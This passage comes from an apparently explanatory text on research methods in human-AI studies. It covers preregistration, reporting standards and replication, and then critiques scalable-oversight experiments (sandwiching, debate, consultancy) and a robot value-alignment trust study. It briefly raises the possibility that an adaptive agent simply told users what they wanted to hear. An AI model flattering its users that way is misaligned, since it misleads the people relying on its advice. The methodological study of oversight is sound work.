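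In a *registered report*, the journal reviews the question and the method before data collection and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result. This removes most of the incentive to find something significant and keeps null results from going unpublished. By early 2023 more than 300 journals offered the format, but Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found none in human-computer interaction. The AI model being studied may change before the review is finished, so the team could ask reviewers to approve a rule for choosing the model, such as the newest version available on the first day of testing.

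Open data let other people repeat the calculations, find errors and try different exclusions. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites a project in which 74% of reanalyses reached the same broad conclusion as the original paper, but only 34% closely matched its estimate. It also cites evidence that about a quarter of articles in fields that require shared data and code contain coding errors that matter.

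Sharing data does not fix a flawed design, however. Anyone who downloaded the twelve pairs of ratings from the original scheduling study would calculate the same 0.75-point difference, and part of it would still be due to practice. Open data also do not reveal the studies that a team never published.

### What the standards ask for

Reporting standards list what a paper should disclose. The American Psychological Association (APA) publishes one set for psychology. Medical journals use CONSORT, a checklist for randomized trials, and its extension CONSORT-AI adds 14 items for trials of AI systems. *Principles and Guidelines* gives 33 guidelines for uplift trials, many of which also cover how to run the study.

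| What readers need to know | APA standards | CONSORT | *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the sample size | How the researchers arrived at it | How the researchers arrived at it | A power analysis at a significance level of 0.005 or stricter |
| Order of conditions | Part of describing the design | In a separate extension for crossover trials | A check on whether task order affects the result |
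| Blinding | Who knew the condition, and any check on whether blinding worked | Who was unaware of the condition, and how | The status of participants, researchers, raters and analysts |
| Exclusions | Criteria and numbers | Numbers and reasons in each group | Preregistered rules, numbers and reasons, and results with and without exclusions |
| Materials | A description of conditions and measures | Enough detail to repeat the treatment | Public instructions, scoring rules, prompts, data and code |
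| Model version | No item specific to AI | In CONSORT-AI | Model, version, settings and prompts |

The order of conditions gets the least attention, because CONSORT's main checklist is designed for trials with separate groups and most uplift trials use separate groups. A team that runs a within-subjects study and follows only the main checklist could omit the information readers most need to judge carryover from one condition to the next.

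CHI has no comparable checklist. Its guide for authors has included a section on transparency since 2020, but in 2023 Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues still saw a need to suggest that the conference make guidelines such as the APA's compulsory. In June 2025 the guide "strongly encouraged" authors to provide supplementary materials but labelled this step optional in the heading. Most items in the table therefore depend on the authors and on which reviewers they get.

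*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard record that combines information about a test, a model and the test run. The record was designed mainly for automated benchmarks, and human participants appear only as part of one group of items. It leaves decisions about procedure, such as pilot runs, to linked documents such as preregistrations. For a study with people, it would be most useful for the last row of the table, because it records settings such as the maximum length of a reply.

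Those settings are often missing even when no human participants are involved. Reuel and colleagues examined about 50,000 benchmark results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to run the test again. No benchmark record contained a link to a preregistration. Their software fills in the records from existing sources, so an empty entry may only mean that those sources had no field for a link.

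The uplift guidelines are the strictest of these standards and the least tested. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that following them improves research. Its distinction between disclosing what one did, sharing the materials, and having an independent party verify them is particularly useful for safety studies. A team that tests whether AI helps people make a pathogen should not publish its tasks and answers, but it could let an outside auditor check them.

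### What researchers report

Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues read 118 papers from CHI 2017 and 127 from CHI 2022. Each percentage below is a share of the papers to which the practice applied.

| Practice | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered a study | 0% | 6% |
| Shared analysis code | 1% | 10% |
| Shared raw quantitative data | 1% | 12% |
| Shared the interview guide | 2% | 25% |
| Gave a reason for the sample size (quantitative) | 1% | 6% |
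| Gave a reason for the sample size (qualitative) | 9% | 14% |
| Shared the questionnaire | 23% | 32% |
| Reported effect sizes | 37% | 52% |
| Reported confidence intervals | 11% | 20% |

The first four practices clearly became more common. The changes in the other five could be due to chance. The coding was generous, because a paper with several studies got credit if any one of them met the criterion.

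Self-reported sharing rates are higher. In an earlier survey of CHI authors, 40% said they shared materials such as software, whereas Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues found an average sharing rate of 12% for such materials in the 2022 papers. The two studies defined sharing differently, but some authors probably also believed they had shared enough.

*Human Factors*, a journal on how people work with technology, has a similar record. *Sample Size Justifications and Open Science Practices in Human Factors (2020–2024)* (Moussaoui, Marra-Dotts and colleagues, 2025) checked every article from those five years and found that most mentioned no open science practices. The journal does better on replication. *The Prevalence of Replication Studies in Human Factors (2020-2024)* (Doane, Munoz Gomez Andrade and colleagues, 2025) found that 8.59% of studies explicitly aimed to replicate earlier work,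 compared with 3% in an older count for human-computer interaction. But about three quarters of the journal's replications shared an author with the original, so independent replications made up only around 2% of studies.

Pilot studies are also often poorly reported. Ticona, Liaqat and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *What Do We Mean by "Pilot Study"*, used a language model to classify 904 CHI papers that mention a pilot. Only 22.3% gave detailed findings from the pilot, and many did not report what the researchers changed because of it. These figures are rough, since a person who checked the model's labels for where papers described their pilots found only 53% to 73% of them correct. Poor reporting matters because a team can call a failed first attempt a pilot and run the study again without counting the failure.

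#### Does poor reporting mean wrong results?

Leichtmann and colleagues checked nine meta-analyses of human-robot interaction for the causes of psychology's replication crisis and found nearly all of them. Median sample sizes ranged from 21 to 37 in the meta-analyses that reported them, effects were mostly small to moderate, and many papers left out basic statistics. This evidence is indirect because it shows that the field works under conditions that produced unreliable results in psychology, but not which of the field's own results are wrong.

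Direct evidence is scarce. One team doubted its own study of 42 people and repeated it three times, with 140, 200 and 396 participants. Most of the original results did not replicate, and the team concluded that its main finding had been a false positive. A different study, with 107 participants, tested a robot and did not find a politeness effect that earlier researchers had found with computers. In a third project, teams in Germany, the United States and Mexico reproduced an effect from psychology, but two of the teams lost the data they needed to test a second hypothesis. Researchers may be more likely to repeat results they distrust, so these cases do not show how often results in the field fail to replicate.

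In *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, however, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025) combined 146 studies that compared how people respond to artificial agents and to other people, and found that the studies' rated quality had no systematic effect on the results. They also found little sign of publication bias. These findings are reassuring, but the main analysis excluded 25 articles because their statistics were incomplete or unsuitable, so the worst-reported work had little chance to affect the comparison.

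#### One reader's verdict

Jason Collins (2025) is much harsher in *Why I don't trust most human-AI interaction experimental research*. He works on using AI to improve financial decisions and has read hundreds of experiments looking for ideas to apply. He describes weak theory, almost no preregistration and samples that are too small, and says that under 10% of the papers he read had openly available data. When he asked authors for their data and materials, about 20% sent them within a day, but most never replied.

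This is one experienced reader's judgement of papers he did not choose at random. His figure for open data is nevertheless close to the 12% at CHI 2022. Several practices at CHI improved from almost nothing between 2017 and 2022, so he is too pessimistic about CHI when he says he sees no trend in the right direction.

Collins does not expect a replication crisis in this field, because rebuilding another team's software takes too much work for anyone to find out which results fail to replicate. He expects practitioners to drop whatever doesn't work. They may well drop a button that nobody clicks, but they are much less likely to drop a false claim that people can catch a model's mistakes, because a company whose staff miss those mistakes may never find out.

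### Four objections

There is good evidence that custom software is hard to share. *Reproducibility in Human-Robot Interaction* (Gunes, Broz and colleagues, 2022) cites a check of 800 papers from a 2017 robotics conference. Only 16 referred to source code that the checkers managed to run, and only one of those ran without extensive extra work. A robot that a laboratory built itself is even harder to copy. But a questionnaire can be shared without any software, and two thirds of the CHI 2022 papers that used one didn't share it. The scheduling team could publish its instructions, goals, drafts and ratings as text files even if its program never ran on another computer.

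In an earlier survey, some CHI authors said they had not shared their data because it was sensitive or because they had never asked participants for permission. Adding a sentence to the consent form solves the second problem, but recordings of children or patients may still have to stay private.

A second complaint is that checklists suit studies that test a hypothesis but fit other research badly. This affects most of the field, since about four fifths of the papers in both CHI samples were exploratory. Requiring a power analysis for 16 interviews would be pointless, and forcing exploratory work into the form of a test would do harm by encouraging HARKing. Leichtmann and colleagues discuss an argument that psychologists often test hypotheses before defining their concepts well enough, in which case more open exploration would help.

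Qualitative studies may need different lists from studies that test hypotheses, and such lists exist. A survey of 295 qualitative researchers produced a 13-item preregistration form for qualitative studies, and qualitative papers at CHI improved faster than quantitative ones in some respects, such as sharing interview guides. This doesn't excuse hypothesis-testing studies that aren't preregistered. Only 27 of the CHI 2022 papers tested hypotheses, and seven papers in the whole sample had a preregistration. Even if all seven were among the 27, about three quarters of the hypothesis-testing papers had none.

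Cost is also an obstacle, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* acknowledges that smaller teams may struggle to meet its demands. It recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when no better estimate exists, and using a significance level of 0.005. With two separate groups and 80% power, that requires roughly 340 to 600 participants, at least three times the median sample size that Paskov and colleagues found for uplift studies. Many teams could not afford this, and if only rich companies could follow the guidelines, they would be left to judge their own products.

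Most items on the lists take far fewer resources. Stating the model version, the order of conditions and the number of exclusions takes an afternoon. A small budget is a good reason to recruit only 40 people, but the team can still report these details, preregister, publish its materials and describe its estimate as imprecise.

The last objection is that a system will be obsolete before anyone can repeat the study. This is often true, but it also weakens the original claim. A result that holds only for one version of one assistant no longer applies to any system in use once the company withdraws that version, even if someone has replicated it. Researchers who want the result to apply to later systems are making a broader claim, which others can test on those systems.

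### Repeating a study when the model has gone

A *direct* replication follows the original procedure as closely as possible, to find out whether the first result was reliable. A *conceptual* replication deliberately changes something, such as the system or the participants, to find out how far the result extends. (Terms differ between fields. Gunes and colleagues call both of these reproductions, while other researchers reserve "reproducing" for repeating the same analysis on the same data.)

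Small changes in procedure can matter when a study is repeated. Gunes and colleagues describe a study of how pedestrians react to a car that appears to drive itself but has a hidden driver. The researchers repeated the experiment on the street in Europe and confirmed that the method worked there. They also built an online version, in which participants were less likely to believe that the car was driving itself. If the online results had differed from those on the street, that weaker belief could have been the reason.

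When the original model no longer exists, researchers can only attempt a conceptual replication with its successor. If that replication fails, the first result may have been a false positive, or the new model may behave differently. Researchers can often use saved outputs from the original model to tell which explanation is right. If the scheduling team archives its participants' goals and both assistants' first drafts, another team can show the old drafts to new participants and add drafts from a current model as a further condition.

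| Difference between the old drafts | Same advantage with the current model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Returns | Yes | The finding is reliable and extends to the current model |
| Returns | No | The finding was reliable but does not extend to the current model |
| Does not return | Yes | The original result is doubtful, and the current model's advantage is a new finding |
| Does not return | No | The original result is doubtful, or people now judge such drafts differently |

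Participants change over time, as models do, so even a replication with identical drafts does not exactly repeat the original study. People who have used AI every day for two years may notice errors that the first group missed. If researchers record how much experience their participants have with AI, a later team can compare the two groups.

Saved outputs are of little use in studies of long conversations. Researchers running these studies can include a model with public weights, which anyone can store and run years later. However, this adds a condition to the study, and the open model may not be the one that readers care about. At a minimum, the team can publish the full conversations so that others can score them again, even though they cannot rerun them.

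A replication also needs enough people to detect an effect smaller than the published one. The original scheduling study found a difference of 0.71 standard deviations of the paired differences. If that estimate is right, a replication with 18 people would have 80% power. If the true effect is half as large, as past replications in psychology suggest it might be, the replication would need about 65 people for the same power. With 18, it would have only about a 30% chance of a significant result, so a non-significant result would be very weak evidence against the first study's finding.

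## Judging two published studies step by step

Researchers make all these decisions within a single study, so the resulting biases can add up or offset each other. A reader who finds several weaknesses still has to work out how much each one affects the result, in which direction, and whether the claim depends on the part in doubt. The two studies below report their methods in enough detail to check. One tests whether people can get reliable answers from a model that has information they lack, and the other tests whether people trust a robot more when it adopts their priorities.

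### The sandwiching experiment

In 2022 no AI system exceeded human ability at every task, so researchers could not directly test methods for overseeing one. Ajeya Cotra had suggested a way round this in 2021, which was to choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts, so that it is "sandwiched" between the two groups. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without expert help, and the experts check the results only at the end. This puts the non-experts in the position everyone would be in with a more capable system, except that the experts can tell them afterwards where they went wrong.

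Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, turned this proposal into an experiment at the AI company Anthropic. They simplified it by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by replacing the experts with an answer key.

The experiment used two sets of four-choice questions. One came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in subjects such as law and sociology. The other came from QuALITY, a reading test about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which usually take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes per question, so they had to rely on the model to find the relevant passages. Five people worked on each set, each answering 100 questions with the model and a different 100 without it.

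| Who answered | Exam questions | Reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts or unhurried readers (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The model did best alone when it wrote out its reasoning 20 times and a scoring model picked the best attempt. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher on both sets.

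#### Four people per task

The human results in the table come from only four people per task, because Bowman and colleagues removed the fifth. Those four gave 400 answers with the model, but if each person's answers correlate with one another at 0.1, the effective sample size is about 37. All four answered the same 100 questions, while the model's scores come from the full question sets, so an easy selection of questions would have raised all four people's scores relative to the model's.

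For the exam questions, the average of 75.4% has a standard error of at least 2.2 points from the choice of 100 questions alone. That figure assumes the four people's successes were unrelated, and it rises to 4.3 points if they always succeeded or failed together. The lead of 9.8 points over the best model result is at least 2.3 of these standard errors, though differences between people add further uncertainty. All eight remaining participants scored above 71% with the model, so the lead does not depend on one or two of them.

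The researchers say they chose quality of work over quantity. Their participants sent pages of notes describing tactics such as resetting the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. Four careful people are enough to discover such tactics but too few to estimate how much the average non-expert would gain, and an estimate based on them could be too high or too low.

#### Removing the most accurate person

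The two removed participants had answered 84% of the exam questions and 89% of the reading questions correctly without help, compared with averages of 57% and 49% for the others. Bowman and colleagues argue that a sandwiching experiment needs people who lack something the model can supply, and these two had scored higher than the model at its best. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought that one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

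Removing them lowered the unaided averages from 62.6% to 57.2% and from 56.7% to 48.6%, which makes the model look more helpful. The size of this bias depends on how the two would have done with the model.

| Assumption about the removed person | Gain on exam questions | Gain on reading questions |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as published | 18.2 points | 28.2 points |
| Scored the same with the model as without it | 14.6 points | 22.6 points |
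| Did only as well as the model alone | 10.9 points | 18.1 points |

Even if using the model had lowered both people's scores to the model's own, people with the model would have averaged 73% and 75%, a smaller gain than published but still higher than the model alone. If the two had kept their high scores, the lead over the model would have been larger than published.

Bowman and colleagues could have avoided at least part of the selection effect by testing candidates on separate questions before the study and fixing a maximum score in advance. They call the effect "real but unavoidable" and acknowledge that it makes failures of assistance harder to observe.

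#### Assisted questions first

Everyone answered all 100 questions with the model before starting the 100 without it. The researchers point out that any learning would raise the unaided scores and so "yield a bias toward a null result". This is true of practice, but fatigue has the opposite effect. Conversations about exam questions averaged 10.9 turns, so participants had done a lot of work before the unaided half began, and tiredness or boredom would have lowered their unaided scores and made the model look more useful. Losing the model may also have discouraged them, as it apparently did in the later experiment with fraction problems.

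It is therefore unclear which way the order biased the gain, although fatigue would have to have lowered unaided scores on the exam questions by 18 points to explain all of it. The order matters much less for the comparison with the model alone, which doesn't use the unaided scores. Starting with the assisted questions even protects that comparison, because participants had not yet done anything else.

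#### Revealing the answers

Participants saw the right answer after each question. Nobody has the answer in real oversight, so this choice probably inflates the scores of people working with the model, who could learn which tactics worked and how far to trust the model on, say, arithmetic. Bowman and colleagues showed the answers because they wanted participants to explore many tactics, and they thought the questions were too varied for one answer to help with the next. The model got its best exam result when they gave it five solved examples, which they did partly because participants had seen answers too.

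Their check found little sign of learning. Five of the eight people did better in the second half of the assisted questions than in the first, and the average improvement was 0.7%. But the margin of error would be about 6 points even if all 800 answers were independent, and comparing halves would hardly show anything people learned from the first ten questions. The researchers accept that feedback removed one of the main difficulties of oversight, recognising when a method is reliable enough to use. They planned to let later participants practise on a different task instead.

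The instructions add a smaller bias in the same direction. The researchers told participants in the reading task that the assistant alone would get less than three quarters of the questions right, and that the goal was to see whether people could reach 80% or 90%. A target like this can make people try harder, although wanting to please the researchers can't by itself raise a score on a multiple-choice test.

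#### What the proof of concept proved

Bowman and colleagues called the experiment a proof of concept, meant to show that existing tasks suited sandwiching. For that, careful people had to do poorly alone and much better with the model. The biases above are too small to overturn that finding for the people they tested. However, when they combined the four people's unaided exam answers in a weighted vote, the group scored 66.0%, about the same as the model's best result, so the model was more capable than the average participant but hardly more capable than the four together.

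The experiment gives much less support to the idea that talking to a model is adequate oversight, as the researchers say. When the combined vote of people using the model reached the highest possible confidence, it was right on 81% of the exam questions and 88% of the reading questions. At the exam rate, a supervisor would be wrong about one in five of their most confident judgments and would miss a great deal.

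### Did people check the model or defer to it?

After reanalysing the 2022 data, *Confirmation bias* (2025) proposes that people may have beaten the model by answering the questions they knew and copying its answers to the rest, without catching it in a mistake.

A rough calculation shows how much deferring to the model could raise scores. Someone who gets 57.2% of four-choice questions right might know 43% of the answers and guess the others. If they stop guessing and copy a model that is right 57.2% of the time, they will score 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572, or about 76%. People with the model scored 75.4%. For the reading questions, the same calculation gives 72%, and people scored 76.8%. Deferring could therefore explain the entire exam result but perhaps not the reading result. This assumes the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't. If questions that are hard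 for people are also hard for the model, deferring would raise scores less.

The reanalysis checked the conversations for signs of this strategy. In the exam task, participants wrote an average of 4.5 messages before correct answers and 5.6 before wrong ones (p = 0.013). The difference was larger in a second dataset from the same researchers, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8. Neither dataset showed this pattern in the reading task, where participants often asked for a quotation and then searched the story to see whether it was real.

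This fits the explanation, but hard questions would produce the same pattern, since people talk longer about them and get them wrong more often. The tests also treat about 400 answers as independent even though they came from four people, so p = 0.013 overstates the evidence. The larger difference in the second dataset makes the pattern more believable but cannot show its cause.

#### A preregistered test with 192 people

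After the reanalysis, the same researchers designed a new study to leave less room for participants' own knowledge. They recruited 192 people on Prolific and gave each person four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered each question, discussed it with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. The researchers had tested the model on every question beforehand and chose each person's four so that it had answered exactly three correctly.

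The researchers had predicted in their preregistration that people with the model would beat the model alone. People started at 55% accuracy, slightly better than guessing, and reached 71% with the model (confidence interval 68% to 74%), significantly below the model's 75% (p = 0.007). Over all 768 answers, people got about 30 fewer right than if they had repeated the model's original answers.

The design addresses the weaknesses of the 2022 experiment. Each person gave only four answers, so the effective sample size is about 590 if answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1. Each person's first answer to a question is the baseline for that question, so neither the order of conditions nor a difference in difficulty can explain the improvement from 55% to 71%. The researchers also list their departures from the plan. Some planned mixed models failed to converge, so they report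 simpler ones as well.

The weak point is the 75% figure, which describes answers GPT-3.5 gave before the study. The model sometimes answered differently when participants asked. In 72 conversations, people ended up right although the model's earlier answer was wrong, and in 20 of these the model supported the right answer from the start. It may also have talked some people out of answers it had previously got right. The comparison is therefore with a fixed set of earlier answers, not exactly with the model that people consulted.

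Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both options before the conversation. They scored 73%, and the others scored 69%. The arguments helped when the model's original answer was wrong, but that finding needs a separate test because it came from an analysis the researchers had not planned.

#### A longer study with online research

A second study addressed the complaint that crowdworkers who get a few minutes per question may not try very hard. It recruited 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of the freelancers also received the model's suggestions for what to look up.

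Accuracy was 73% with the suggestions and 74% without them (p = 0.19). Each person answered enough questions to make this null result informative. The confidence interval for the effect runs from roughly 3 percentage points worse to 1 point better, which rules out a substantial benefit from this kind of help. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help a non-expert, so better suggestions might still work.

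Participants also became more confident in the model's answer after their research, even when that answer was wrong. This is the confirmation bias mentioned in the paper's title. It could affect any oversight method in which people know the model's answer before they start checking.

The researchers changed the pay and instructions partway through. The first 67 people received a flat fee per question, while the remaining 39 also earned $15 for each correct answer. The suggestions significantly reduced accuracy in the first group but made no significant difference in the second. The change applied to both conditions, so it did not favour either, but the combined estimate is an average over two somewhat different studies.

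Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. This is only weak evidence that the model's answers did not help people who had a search engine, because the interval around this average runs from 64% to 82% and the researchers did not assign people to this group at random.

#### Why this is not a direct replication

It would be easy to read 71% against 75% as a failed replication of 75% against 66%. But almost everything differed between the experiments.

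| Feature | Bowman and colleagues | *Confirmation bias*, study with 192 people |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant | GPT-3.5 |
| Questions | Four options, exams and timed reading | Two options, law, medicine and Lojban |
| People's own accuracy | 57% and 49% | 55%, close to guessing |
| Questions per person with the model | 100 | 4 |
| Instructions | Suggestions for using the assistant | A tutorial that included tactics from the 2022 participants |

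The change of questions may matter most. People who score 55% on two-choice questions behave as if they know 10% of the answers. If they used those answers and copied the model on the rest, they would score 77.5% in the new study, so their own knowledge could add only 2.5 points to the model's score. In the 2022 exam task, the same strategy gave an advantage of more than 18 points over the model's direct answers.

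The new study's results are therefore compatible with the 2022 figures. People add something to a model when they know things it doesn't, but little or nothing when they have to judge its claims in a field they know nothing about. The new study is the better guide to overseeing systems that know more than their supervisors about nearly everything.

### Judges and sessions in the debate experiments

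Debate experiments have the same counting problem, because each judge usually decides several debates. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debates between two people with consultancies, in which one person advised the judge and argued for the right answer half the time. The debaters and advisers argued about stories that the judge could not read. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies (p = 0.04).

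| Study and condition | Judges | Answers or sessions | Effective sample size if one judge's results correlate at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, per task with the model | 4 | 400 | 37 |
| *Confirmation bias*, study with 192 people | 192 | 768 | 591 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | up to 19 | 154 | 90 |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultancy | up to 19 | 96 | 68 |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate | 51 | 448 | 252 |
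| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, consultancy | 68 | 448 | 287 |

Michael and colleagues calculated the p-value of 0.04 as if every session were independent, which they acknowledge is not strictly true. Judges clearly differed in skill, since the best two made no mistakes in 36 debates. With the effective sample sizes above, p would be about 0.11. That is probably too pessimistic, because many people judged both debates and consultancies, which cancels part of the difference in skill. Still, the evidence is weaker than the published p-value implies.

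Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team and knew what result the team hoped for, which may have favoured debate. Practice, however, probably helped consultancy, because the team ran debates from February 2023 but added consultancy only in June, when many judges already had experience.

The 2025 experiment with AI debaters has far more judges, and its regression models account for repeated answers from the same person. Its ten-point advantage for debate (70.1% against 60.0%) would remain significant with the effective sample sizes in the table. But the design favours debate in two ways. Everyone did the consultancy sessions first, and the researchers kept only 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well.

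Before hearing any arguments, the judges were right in 63.2% of the debate sessions and 61.4% of the consultancy sessions, so the selected judges did not know much more about the topic. They may still have been better at weighing arguments, which is what the researchers selected them for. Comparing the same 51 people in both conditions would remove this selection effect, but not the effect of practice.

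### A robot that adopts its user's priorities

These oversight experiments use an answer key to determine who is right. Studies of value alignment usually have none, because people legitimately want different things. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) dealt with this in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* by reducing values to a single trade-off.

The study's 24 participants, all students at the University of Michigan, searched 40 sites in a simulated town for threats. Before each site, an "intelligent agent" advised them whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Using the vehicle took about 15 seconds, while meeting a threat without it reduced the simulated soldier's health by 5 points. Someone who cares mostly about health will use the vehicle more often than someone who cares mostly about time. The researchers call the agent aligned to the extent that it weighs health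 against time as its user does.

Each student completed three missions, with a different version of the agent in each:

- The *non-learner* assumed that the student shared its own fixed priorities.
- The *non-adaptive learner* estimated the student's priorities from their choices, and used the estimate to predict their behaviour, but continued to give advice based on its own priorities.
- The *adaptive learner* estimated the student's priorities and adopted them.

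The software estimates people's priorities by Bayesian updating. It assumes that they follow advice with probability t + (1 − t)p, where t is their trust and p is the chance that they would have chosen that action anyway. After each choice, it gives more weight to the priorities that made the choice likely. For example, if a student uses the vehicle against the agent's advice, the software raises its estimate of how much they care about health. Following advice reveals less, especially when trust is high, because a trusting person might have followed any advice.

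| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust during the mission (0–1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Trust after the last site (0–1) | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 34.5 | 35.0 | 60.6 |
| Choices that matched the advice (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Performance (0–100) | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

The three versions differed significantly on every measure except performance. The *non-adaptive learner* is a particularly good control. It learned as much as the adaptive version could, yet people trusted it no more than they trusted the version that learned nothing. The extra trust therefore came from changing the advice, not from the learning itself.

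#### Order, practice and blinding

Bhat and colleagues used a Latin square with three orders, which is a sound way to balance practice effects over 120 sites. If they divided the 24 participants equally, each order had eight.

Three orders cannot also balance which version came immediately before each of the others. Participants trusted the two versions with fixed priorities almost equally, so it matters little here which of them the adaptive version followed. Six orders with four people each would have removed the problem without adding participants.

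Contrast effects are harder to dismiss. After a mission with an agent that kept recommending unwelcome risks, a student may be especially pleased with one that doesn't, and a student who starts with the adaptive version may judge the others more harshly. Both reactions would widen the gap in trust, so counterbalancing the order cannot remove the effect. Comparing only first missions would avoid the problem, but with eight people per version, that comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more. The observed differences in average trust were about 1 standard deviation.

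The blinding was good. The researchers told students only to protect the soldier and finish quickly, not which version of the agent they had. Software gave the advice through the same screen each time, so no label or experimenter could make one version sound better. Students could notice that one agent agreed with them more, but that was the feature under test.

#### Trust scales and timing

Students moved a trust slider after every site and answered a nine-question trust questionnaire after each mission. Collecting both was wise, because the result doesn't depend on a single late rating or a single question. The average scores are far from the top of the scale, so a ceiling effect is unlikely to have hidden much difference in trust.

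The repeated ratings, unlike the questionnaire, show how trust changed during the mission. With the adaptive version, trust after the last site (0.64) was almost the same as the average over the mission (0.65). With the two fixed versions, it ended about 0.1 below the average. Adapting seems to have preserved trust that the fixed versions lost, rather than created it.

Asking 120 times could have enlarged the differences between versions. Each time, the screen reminded students of the advice, their own choice and whether there had been a threat. The mission clock stopped so that nobody had to hurry, and the reminders help memory, but they also prompted students to judge the agent by how the last site turned out, more often than they might have done unprompted. The study also measured students' intention to rely on the agent with only six of the ten items from an existing scale, which weakens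 the scale's validation.

#### Analysis and the missing difference in performance

Bhat and colleagues averaged each student's trust ratings by mission and compared the averages with a repeated-measures analysis, so they did not treat the study's 2,880 ratings as independent. They corrected for comparing three pairs of versions but not for testing seven outcomes. The differences in trust would still be significant after that second correction, since the largest of the relevant p-values was 0.003.

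The data do not show that objective performance was the same across the three versions, although the researchers describe it that way. The performance score combines the soldier's remaining health and the remaining time, weighted by the priorities each student stated before the mission. If a student's scores in two missions correlate at 0.5, the confidence interval for the adaptive version's advantage over the non-learner runs from about 2 points worse to 13 points better, so the study could easily have missed a useful improvement. Students did believe they had performed better with the adaptive version.

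#### Agreement and alignment

Students' choices matched the adaptive agent's advice at 35.6 of 40 sites, compared with about 28 for the other two versions. The agent may have adapted to the students, in which case a sceptic could say it simply told them what they wanted to hear, or students who trusted the agent may have followed its advice. Bhat and colleagues favour the first explanation because students seem to have made similar choices with all three versions, having enough information to decide for themselves.

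If so, the adaptive agent behaved in a more aligned way, by the study's own definition. It may also have been useful mainly because it agreed with students, since they already knew what to do. Students reported less workload with it, which is a separate benefit. To distinguish alignment from agreement, researchers would need sites where a person's priorities call for a different action from their first impulse. Comparing the priorities the software learned with those students stated would test alignment more directly than measuring trust or agreement.

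The study also covers only part of the theory it set out to test. In a computer simulation, Bhat and colleagues had found that misaligned priorities damage trust when threats are common but matter little when threats are rare. The experiment with students had threats at 23 of 40 sites, so it supports the prediction for dangerous missions but does not test the one for safe missions. The simulation cannot fill this gap because its simulated people gained and lost trust by rules the researchers had built in. The researchers add that most people care more about health than time in such a task, so the results may differ where priorities are more evenly divided.

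### The claims that survive

The table lists the main design choices in both studies. The last column gives the claims that the bias in the same row does not undermine.

| Study | Design choice | Likely direction of bias | Claim about behaviour that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues | Four people per task, all with the same questions | None in particular, but the estimate is imprecise | These eight people got more accurate answers with the model than it gave alone |
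| Bowman and colleagues | Removed the most accurate person | Enlarges the gain over working alone | The model helped, by about 11 and 18 points even if the removed people had sunk to its level |
| Bowman and colleagues | Assisted questions first | Practice shrinks the gain, fatigue enlarges it | People with the model beat the model alone, a comparison that needs no unaided scores |
| Bowman and colleagues | Revealed each answer | Favours people with the model | People can draw better answers from a model while someone tells them when they are right |
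| Bowman and colleagues | Questions that people could partly answer themselves | Favours people with the model | People and a model can combine what each knows, whether or not people can catch its errors |
| Bhat and colleagues | Three orders, every student used every version | Balances practice, but contrast may enlarge the gap in trust | Students who could compare the versions trusted the adaptive one more |
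| Bhat and colleagues | Did not reveal which version was which | Removes the effect of labels | The agent's advice, and not its description, caused the difference in trust |
| Bhat and colleagues | Trust rating after every site | May enlarge the gap by drawing attention to outcomes | Trust was higher with the adaptive version, on the questionnaire as well |
| Bhat and colleagues | 24 people and a variable performance score | May hide a real improvement | The adaptive agent's advice matched students' choices more often, with its effect on performance unknown |
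| Bhat and colleagues | Frequent threats only | Probably makes alignment look more important than it is in safer tasks | Adopting a user's priorities preserves trust in a risky simulated task |
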